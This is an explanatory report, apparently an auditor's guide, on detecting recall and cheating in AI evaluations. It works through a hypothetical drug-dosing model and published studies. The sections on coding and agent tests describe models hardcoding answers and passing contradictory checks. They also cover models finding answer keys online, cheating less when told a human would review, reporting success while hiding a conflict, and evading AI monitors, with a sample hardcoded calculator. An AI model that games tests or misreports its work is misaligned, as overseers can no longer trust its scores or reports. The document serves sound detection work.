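To detect this, the auditor needs templates that the developer has never seen, and must compare the scores as well as the drops. Suppose the dosing model scores 92% on both the public questions and their rewrites, but 80% on both the rewritten and original versions of equally difficult questions from private templates. Both drops are zero, so the excess drop is too, but the model scores 12 points lower on dosing problems that its developer could not train it on.

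## Changing the rules of the task

A counterfactual test changes a rule of the task so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer. A model that has practised thousands of rewrites can still fail it. The auditor states the changed rule and works out in advance which wrong answer a model would give if it followed the usual one. The number of times that answer appears measures how much the model relies on recall.

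### A dosing question with an unusual rule

Suppose the public test asks for a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, at a usual rate of 5 mg per kg of body weight. The patient weighs 64 kg, the solution contains 40 mg per mL, and the answer is 8 mL. The auditor changes the rule and the patient:

> For this exercise, a hospital's protocol sets gentamicin at 3 mg per kg instead of the usual 5. The patient weighs 80 kg, and the solution contains 40 mg per mL. How many mL make one dose?

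| Answer | Where it comes from | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mL | 3 × 80 = 240 mg, and 240 / 40 = 6 | The model applied the new rule |
| 10 mL | 5 × 80 = 400 mg, and 400 / 40 = 10 | The model applied the usual rule to the new patient |
| 8 mL | The answer to the public question | The model recalled that question |
| 240 mL | 3 × 80, without the division | The model missed the last step |
| Anything else | No obvious source | An arithmetic slip or a misreading |

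The new weight makes it possible to distinguish two of these causes. If the patient still weighed 64 kg, a model that applied the usual rule and a model that had memorised the question would both answer 8 mL.

If the model gets 150 of 200 such questions right, and 35 of its 50 wrong answers are the ones the usual rule would give, habit probably explains most of its errors. The matches are convincing because a random slip would rarely produce the same number as the usual rule. Chance matches are more common in a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that picked at random among the three wrong ones would choose the usual rule's answer about 17 times in 50.

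A model might also answer 10 mL on purpose. A safe product should query an order that departs from the normal dose, so the auditor should clearly mark the protocol as hypothetical and count queries separately from errors. The transcript can help show whether the answer was deliberate. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a model's written steps as well as its answers, because accuracy alone does little to locate the source of a mistake.

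### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to 11 tasks and four models of the time. One task was two-digit addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when its sum reaches nine, so 35 + 48 is 84. A model that adds in base 10 instead gets 83.

A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To check for this, the team gave each model a much simpler question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

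| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 90 degrees | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
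| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

GPT-4 kept almost none of its apparent skill on the chess task, where guessing would score 50%. On the addition task, it passed the check nine times in ten, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the 60-point drop.

Two other results suggest that GPT-4 relied on habit. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. The team also asked it to write code that drew objects upside down or on their side. For objects with a usual way up, such as a house, its success rate fell from 93.1% to 21.3% when the drawing had to be turned by 90 degrees. GPT-4 often drew the house upright instead. For objects with no usual way up, where the raters didn't require a particular orientation, the success rate fell only from 76.2%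 to 69.8%.

But when the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The test without examples had measured what the model did by default, which was well below what it could do with help. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

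All these scores come from 2023 models and don't show how a current model would do, but auditors can still use the test design, including the comprehension checks.

### Proteins and robots

Counterfactual tests also work on systems that don't produce text. Drug researchers use "co-folding" models, such as AlphaFold 3, to predict the shape of a protein and the position of a small molecule attached to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the proteins so that the molecule should no longer fit. A model that had learned the physics should then place the molecule elsewhere, while one that relied on familiar patterns might leave it where it was.

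Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways: with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which leaves the binding pocket bare; with a bulky amino acid, which fills it; and with amino acids of opposite size and chemical character. Four models largely kept the ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The team then tested the same three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. More than half of the molecules it had placed correctly in the original protein stayed in the same position.

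Predicting the old position is a recall error only if that position is now wrong, and the researchers used physics simulations to check this for CDK2. The simulated ATP was in its pocket 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% in the stripped version, and 0% in the filled and reversed versions. A model that left the ATP in the stripped version's pocket was therefore not clearly mistaken, and the results for the other two versions are much stronger evidence.

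The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. When the team added small chemical groups to a sugar molecule to weaken its hold on another protein, the model Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first addition. The paper treats this as the expected response, but in the simulation the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time. An auditor who counted any change of answer as correct would have credited Chai-1 for what was probably a mistake.

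The models may have failed because much of their input stayed the same. Most of them look up related proteins before predicting a structure, and Masters and colleagues think this search probably returns the same relatives after a few amino acids have changed. Memory of one particular complex can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four models also kept a drug-like molecule in place on a protein that none of them had trained on.

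*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined the range of shapes that Boltz-2, a newer model, can generate. It found physically sensible movements, but also a bias towards structures near the model's training data. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy in predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, especially when the effect is large.

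Robots provide the plainest examples of recall. LIBERO is a widely used simulated test in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting salad dressing in a basket. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes for three models that scored over 90% on the original test. When the team replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before.

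The fall to 0.0% success reported in the paper's summary occurred under some changes but not all. The model pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects had moved. The benchmark also combines changed tasks with rewordings and new colours that leave the task the same, so an overall score would mix two different faults.

Two later benchmarks cover more kinds of disturbance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 tasks that vary seven factors. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies disturbances at three strengths and tests a newer model, GR00T-N1.7. That model's success rate stayed at about 61% to 62% at all three levels of paraphrased instructions, which by itself could mean that it understood the instructions or ignored them. Its success rate fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors increased, so the wording of the instructions evidently did affect the robot's actions.

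### Problems that also became harder

Changing a rule can make a problem harder as well as unfamiliar. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from the competition test MATH and had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each, with as few edits as possible. Both versions have new answers, but the original method solves only the simple one and fails on the hard one.

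| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, but the drops don't show how much the models relied on memorised methods. The writers were told to produce problems that need deeper understanding and harder techniques, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably do worse on the hard versions too.

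The wrong answers are more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and each speaker must sit next to the following one. The answer is then 1/36, because only a third of the possible orders put the middle person second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

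Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to a changed problem matched the answer to the original. For 15 of the 18 models, these matches made up less than 10% of the errors. But when they read 20 errors from each of two models, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Because they read only 20 errors per model, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

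Part of the gap arises because a model can treat a changed problem like the original and still give a new answer. One original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version asked for the smallest integer that satisfies a similar one. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the right answer, 10, but also gave 13, as if the question still asked for every solution. An automatic check for the old answer would miss this error. The auditor of the dosing model should therefore read a sample of the wrong answers as well as count the predicted ones.

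The team also tried placing the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the changed problem. On the hard versions, this helped models solve some problems but led them to wrong answers on others they had solved without it. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. A dosing product that looks up similar past orders could make the same kind of error after a hospital changes its protocol.

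### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have debated added difficulty most closely over letter-string analogies. In one such puzzle, "pqrs" becomes "pqrt", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm". In 2023, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

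Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested that conclusion in *Response* (2023) by giving GPT-3 a shuffled alphabet. In some of their puzzles, the letters also moved two places instead of one. If the new alphabet swaps "e" and "m", the letter after "l" is "e", so the correct answer is "ijke", and "ijkm" is the error expected from recalling the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did worse on the shuffled puzzles, and an early study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also found that models struggled with them.

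The original team replied that the new puzzles also required counting, because a model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model used code to look up letter positions without being told to, and it scored about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

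This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule behind many of the puzzles. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Either the code or the written reasoning could have produced the improvement. The test with code also used only 60 puzzles of each type, too few to rule out a ten-point gap between the model and people.

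Later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reported a larger study with comprehension checks. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, and the simplest puzzles require little more counting than that. But across all the alphabets, GPT-4 solved 45% of the simplest puzzles, while people solved 75%.

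Lewis and Mitchell also changed a puzzle in which the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. The blank had always been in the bottom-right corner. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% before and 77% after. Counting is unlikely to explain the drop, since GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. But the change may have added another difficulty. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing to write, and filling a gap in the middle may be harder for a model that must reply briefly. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models that reason in writing first, so their results can't show whether this difficulty caused the drop.

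Both sides have a point, because they are assessing different claims. Webb and colleagues asked whether the model can reason by analogy once other obstacles are removed, while Lewis and Mitchell asked whether it does so reliably when the puzzle looks unfamiliar. A hospital buys the whole system, so it mainly needs the answer to the second question, from tests that use the tools the product will have.

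### Keeping a second difficulty out

The dispute suggests that a changed task should add no difficulty beyond that of the new rule. Where that is impossible, the auditor should measure the extra difficulty separately. As with rewritten questions, any new numbers should be as easy to calculate with as the old ones.

A useful comparison puts the same unusual rule into a question where the model has no habit to overcome. The auditor can do this by replacing gentamicin with an invented drug. The scores might look like this:

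| Drug | Stated rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin | 5 mg per kg (usual) | 92% |
| Invented drug | 3 mg per kg | 89% |
| Gentamicin | 3 mg per kg | 77% |

The last two sets of questions are identical except for the drug's name, so the 12-point gap between them measures the effect of the familiar rule. The 3-point gap between the first two could come from the different numbers or from the invented drug. Without the invented drug, the auditor might have attributed all 15 points to the familiar rule.

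Evaluators can also check comprehension by asking the model how many milligrams per kilogram the protocol specifies. The check has to be much simpler than the task. Wu and colleagues admit that their check for the programming task required the model to run a little code, so a failure could reflect weak programming instead of a misunderstood rule.

The auditor should give the model a calculator and the hospital's drug reference, because the company's claim allows both. But the reference will list gentamicin at 5 mg per kg. Unless the auditor edits that entry, the test will partly measure which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

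### How well people cope with changed rules

Wu and colleagues suggested that people could adapt to unfamiliar rules if they had enough time, but did not test anyone. The analogy studies did test people, and the results varied with the puzzle. On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about equally well with normal alphabets, shuffled ones and alphabets made of symbols. When the puzzles required one more step of abstraction, people's accuracy averaged 36% and dropped substantially with symbols. Webb and colleagues found that people, like GPT-4, did worse when the letters moved two places instead of one.

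People, like GPT-4, sometimes gave wrong answers that followed a different but defensible rule. Such answers made up 46% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in the early study by Lewis and Mitchell. A marking scheme that accepts only one answer will count them as failures of reasoning.

Requiring that a model's score never fall when a rule changes would therefore be unreasonable, because careful pharmacists might not meet that standard either. The auditor can instead have pharmacists answer both versions with the same reference and calculator, and judge the model on how much more its accuracy falls than theirs. The participants should be pharmacists rather than online volunteers like those in the analogy studies, because the claim is about clinical work.

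However, matching people is not enough for a pass. If a badly written protocol reduced pharmacists' accuracy to 80%, a model that also scored 80% would still be unsafe. The standard should therefore include a minimum accuracy as well as a comparison with people. It should also cover only changes that fall within the claim, such as new guidance on a drug, and not unrelated tasks such as addition in base 9.

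That standard should set a separate limit for recall errors, because they are more dangerous than an equal number of random slips. Random slips are spread across patients and drugs, whereas a model that keeps applying last year's rule can give the same wrong dose to every patient on the drug until somebody notices.

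## Finding hardcoded answers in coding and agent tests

In most coding tests, a program runs the model's code on some inputs and marks it by comparing each output with the expected one. Each comparison is called a check. Code that special-cases those inputs can earn full marks without solving the problem. Agent tests have a similar weakness. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it may come across the answer through those tools before working it out.

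Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described both problems in December 2025 after searching the centre's own test records. They call it "grader gaming" when a solution satisfies the marking program without doing the task, and "solution contamination" when an agent finds the answer during the test. Solution contamination can spoil even a test newer than the model.

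Models can pick up these habits in training. Developers often reward a coding model when its attempt passes automatic checks, so a shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real solution. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. CAISI's *Background* to the findings counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent, because the score then no longer measures the skill. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to settle whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

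### A dose calculator that calculates nothing

Suppose the dosing company has a coding agent write the calculator that its model uses. The agent can see three checks:

| Patient's weight | Ordered dose | Solution | Expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg | 4 mg/kg | 40 mg/mL | 7 mL |
| 60 kg | 6 mg/kg | 40 mg/mL | 9 mL |
| 80 kg | 3 mg/kg | 40 mg/mL | 6 mL |

It writes this function:

```python
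def dose_ml(weight_kg, mg_per_kg, mg_per_ml):
    answers = {(70, 4, 40): 7, (60, 6, 40): 9, (80, 3, 40): 6}
    return answers.get((weight_kg, mg_per_kg, mg_per_ml), 0)
```

The function looks for the three inputs in a list and returns 0 for every other patient. It passes all three checks. A hidden check with a 50 kg patient, a dose of 4 mg/kg and a concentration of 40 mg/mL exposes the hardcoding, because the function returns 0 instead of the correct 5 mL.

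That hidden check would miss a subtler fault. Suppose the function instead returned `weight_kg * mg_per_kg / 40`. It would pass the visible checks and the hidden one, because all four use a 40 mg/mL solution. With a 20 mg/mL solution, the 50 kg patient needs 10 mL but would get 5 mL, half the correct dose, whether the agent wrote the 40 carelessly or to fit the checks.

### Hidden checks

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about and that use different values from the visible checks. These extra checks work like a small held-out test for one piece of code.

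*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden checks on 30 large programming tasks. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table of the outputs that the visible checks expected. The table passed 97% of the visible checks and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible checks and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between attempts used the visible score, so it kept the table.

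Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden scores the "reward hacking gap", but poor engineering and harder hidden checks can also widen it. In one database program, the features worked separately but failed together, so the program passed every visible check but only 35% of the hidden ones. The team found failures of this kind far more often than deliberate exploits. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as you would expect if poor engineering were the cause. The hidden checks were harder because they combined features that the visible ones tested separately. To detect special-casing, an auditor should change the test values but keep the difficulty the same.

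*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) came closer to this. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and hid a random 30% of each problem's checks, up to ten. Some honest solutions passed the visible checks and failed a hidden one, usually because they were slow or overlooked an unusual case. Each of these failed only one hidden check, so the number of failures can help distinguish honest solutions from hardcoded ones. In three other cases, Claude Sonnet 4's code passed every check, visible and hidden, with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. The original checks covered too few kinds of input, and the hidden checks had the same gap because they were a random sample of the originals.

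### Randomly generated checks

An auditor can also have a program generate new checks for every run. For the dose calculator, it would draw a weight, a dose and a concentration at random and compare the function's output with a trusted formula. Without a trusted formula, the program can test relationships that must hold. Doubling the patient's weight should double the volume, and doubling the concentration should halve it. The function with the fixed 40 passes the weight test but fails the concentration test. The list of three answers returns 0 for almost any random patient, so it passes both tests, because 0 doubled or halved is still 0. The program should therefore also check that the volume is above zero.

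If the code is wrong for a share *f* of the inputs that the program draws, the chance that *n* checks find the fault is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1%, 300 checks find the fault about 95% of the time. If the code is wrong for only one of a million possible patient combinations, they find it about 0.03% of the time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes similar code. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct search method, then added a line that gave a wrong answer for one exact input because a faulty visible check required that answer.

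Random checks also work poorly when most inputs have the same right answer. Gabor and colleagues describe shortcuts that computed the answer for small cases and returned a fixed value, such as 0, for all large ones. For a dose calculator with a maximum dose, the test program should draw extra patients whose calculated doses fall just below or just above the maximum, because errors are most likely there and a purely random draw seldom includes such patients.

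### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the checks so that they contradicted the instructions. In the dosing example, one check would require 8 mL for the 70 kg patient, although the instructions imply 7 mL, so a correct calculator would fail it. If the code passes, the agent has either tampered with the checks or written code that breaks the instructions.

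The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer of one check. The "conflicting" version adds a second check with the same input and a different answer, so that no ordinary function can pass both. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the changes. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the researchers then ran the project's own fix and the unrepaired code against the new checks, and dropped the task if either passed. That left 349 tasks. They took another 103 from LiveCodeBench without this screening. They instructed the agents to stop if a check was faulty, and not to modify the checks.

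*ImpossibleBench* reports that GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. An honest agent would have scored close to zero. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

Pass rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting contest problems under loose instructions, but 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty check. Giving agents a way to hand a conflicting SWE-bench task to a human cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by much less. A pass under loose instructions is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because an agent told to "follow the specification and pass all tests" has to break one of the two instructions.

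Ozer and Nti repeated the idea in September and October 2026 with newer models and 20 small tasks. Four of each task's five checks agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, and also that the task would count as accepted when all the checks passed. Each model had 120 runs:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Of those, runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
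|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The last column matters to a buyer because Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done and asked for the check to be corrected, while Gemini reported success and did not mention the conflict. When the researchers added a short instruction to follow the specification, leave the faulty check failing and report the problem, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs.

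An auditor who announces a review could also see less special-casing than customers do. In an analysis not planned in advance, a note that a human would review every file change cut Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less too, but the note had little effect on DeepSeek and Qwen.

A model that doesn't cheat on impossible tasks may still cheat on other kinds of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. The share of runs that two AI judges classed as reward hacking ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude Opus model. These results don't conflict with those from the impossible tasks, because the tasks differed and the model versions may have too. Together, the results suggest that an auditor should test a product on the kind of work it does.

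Contradictory checks measure a model's tendency to special-case tests, but they can't show whether a particular score is inflated. A model that special-cases when it is stuck may still solve ordinary tasks honestly. The tendency matters more when a benchmark has faulty checks, as OpenAI found in many SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine problems whose checks rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, but in only one of the 145 sound problems.

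### Reading the code

Hardcoding usually leaves traces in the program. *TestJack* (2026) describes a search in which the auditor lists every number and piece of text in the new code and in the checks, then has a person examine the matches. In the three-answer calculator, nearly every number matches. Some matches are harmless, such as zeros and standard error messages, and a 0.85 in a kidney-function formula is probably the usual correction for women. A match with an exact expected output is much harder to explain innocently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a related sign, code that takes a different path when given a sample input or a file name from the checks.

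A careful reader can also catch faults that leave no suspicious list. The calculator with the fixed 40 never uses the concentration it receives.

AI models can do much of this reading. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the problem and the finished code and asked whether the solution was legitimate. On problems with reliable checks, it raised one false alarm and caught every case of cheating the team knew of. The evidence is thin because only 12 of the 308 solutions were true cases. People fully reviewed only the 27 solutions that the tools had flagged and a sample of the rest, so both the tools and the reviewers may have missed some cheating.

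Reading the code requires access, which a regulator may not have. Reading the code also won't reveal answers that a language model has memorised, because they don't appear in the program. And a repair that the agent copied from a later version of the software looks just like one it worked out, so only a record of the agent's actions can reveal the copying.

### Reading transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating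 had succeeded.

| Test | What the agent did | Share of transcripts in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version), on known software flaws | Got the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

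These are lower bounds, and they average over models that behaved very differently. CAISI found SWE-bench passes without a real repair in 5 of o4-mini's 498 tasks (1.0%) and in none of the other four models' tasks. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model guessed at a Cybench answer at least once, and no guess was right.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of attempts in July 2026. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with stated limits, and an AI monitor looked for actions outside them. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's charts:

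| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Zhong and colleagues had generally found more cheating in more capable models, but they tested older models on different tasks. AISI's rates count attempts, and its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, so the rates don't mean that about a tenth of its published results are false. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases.

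Models' own accounts of their behaviour were unreliable. When questioned by AISI, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases. But in the small coding tasks that Ozer and Nti used, the reasoning mentioned the conflict in 454 of 467 cheating runs. A blatant conflict in a short task is probably much easier to notice and write about than a boundary in a long one.

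AI reviewers miss more cheating on more complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested two reviewers on transcripts known to contain cheating. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed transcripts included a plausible engineering reason for the change, so a reviewer should compare the change with the instructions and give little weight to the agent's explanation. A reviewer that catches half of all cheating will report about half the true rate, unless the auditor measures its miss rate on known cases and corrects for it.

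Reviewers can also be too strict. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks. On one task, it flagged the same pattern in all eight models, but then concluded that the pattern was better read as ordinary engineering. CAISI found that its reviewers raised fewer false alarms once they had the intended solution and clearer task rules.

### How to score a run that involved cheating

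When reviewers find cheating, someone has to decide how to treat the score. Suppose the dosing model had web access during the public test and got 368 of the 400 questions right, but the transcripts show that it found 40 of those answers in a published answer key.

| Treatment of the 40 answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 368 / 400 = 92% |
| Count them as wrong | 328 / 400 = 82% |
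| Leave those questions out | 328 / 360 = 91% |

Counting those 40 questions as wrong may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of them without copying the answer. Leaving them out assumes that they were no harder than the rest. If the model searched for answers mainly when it was stuck, 91% is too high.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had recorded for any other public model in its usual agent set-up.

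| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

That interval is so wide because leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

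The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. In March 2026, Anthropic reported unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. It then closed the loophole and reran the flagged tasks for one Claude Opus 4.6 result, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

### When looking something up is part of the ability

A dosing model shouldn't lose marks for checking a maximum dose in a reference book, since that is proper practice for a pharmacist too. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives its AI judge a useful rule for such cases: a search is legitimate if it supplies the knowledge to work out the answer, but cheating if it supplies the answer to that very task. The judge goes by what the agent obtained, whichever site it visited, and doesn't penalise a solution the agent worked out after searching for the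 answer and failing to find it.

This rule allows the dosing model to find the usual rate for gentamicin but not the test's answer key. A harder case is a hospital handbook with a worked example that happens to match the test patient. The auditor can ask whether the handbook would be just as useful for the next patient. Its method would be, but its final number would help only if that patient had the same weight and prescription. CAISI applies a similar standard to software repairs, because a programmer fixing a new fault can't look up a fix that nobody has written yet.

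Blocking the internet prevents many of these disputes, but it can make the test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because it had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. It also narrowed a rule that had forbidden agents to look up further details of a software flaw. Agents may now download and inspect the program's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up somebody else's analysis of the flaw.

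For the dosing model, the auditor should block everything except the tools the company's claim allows. If the company wants to sell the model with web search, the claim has to say so, and the auditor should test the model with web search on private questions whose answers are not online.

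## Working out what the numbers show

A score of 92% can describe either how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test or how well it would do across the wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

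If the dosing model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%. Its generalised accuracy is less certain, because another 400 questions of the same kind might have suited it slightly better or worse. The standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 89% to 95%.

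This interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. It applies to the whole task population only if the 400 questions are a random sample of it, which the company has not shown. If the test leaves out patients with kidney failure, no formula can correct for their absence.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that is common in other sciences. For the dosing audit, it could take this form:

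log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *d* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, and *a* sets the dosing model's general level of accuracy. Each question has its own *u*, which is higher for easier questions, and the method assumes these values follow a bell curve. The last term is zero for original questions (*v* = 0) and *d* for rewritten ones (*v* = 1), so *d* measures the effect of rewriting. Długosz and colleagues used an equation of this form to re-analyse GSM-Symbolic.

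On 22 language models and three public benchmarks, mixed models gave similar accuracies to simple averages but narrower intervals. They also estimate how hard each question is. NIST's *New Report* found that question writers' difficulty ratings on the science test GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. Two versions of a dosing question that pharmacists judge equally hard may therefore not be equally hard for the model, which is another reason to use a control set.

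The extra precision depends on assumptions, including that question difficulty follows a bell curve. That assumption may fail if the dosing model has memorised some of the answers, because those questions may form a separate cluster of very easy ones. The method also needs several answers to each question, from repeated runs or from other models, to distinguish a hard question from an unlucky wrong answer.

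### Comparing each question with its variant

Suppose the auditor writes one variant of each public question, and the dosing model gets 352 of the 400 variants right. The results for each pair are:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 338 | 30 | 368 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

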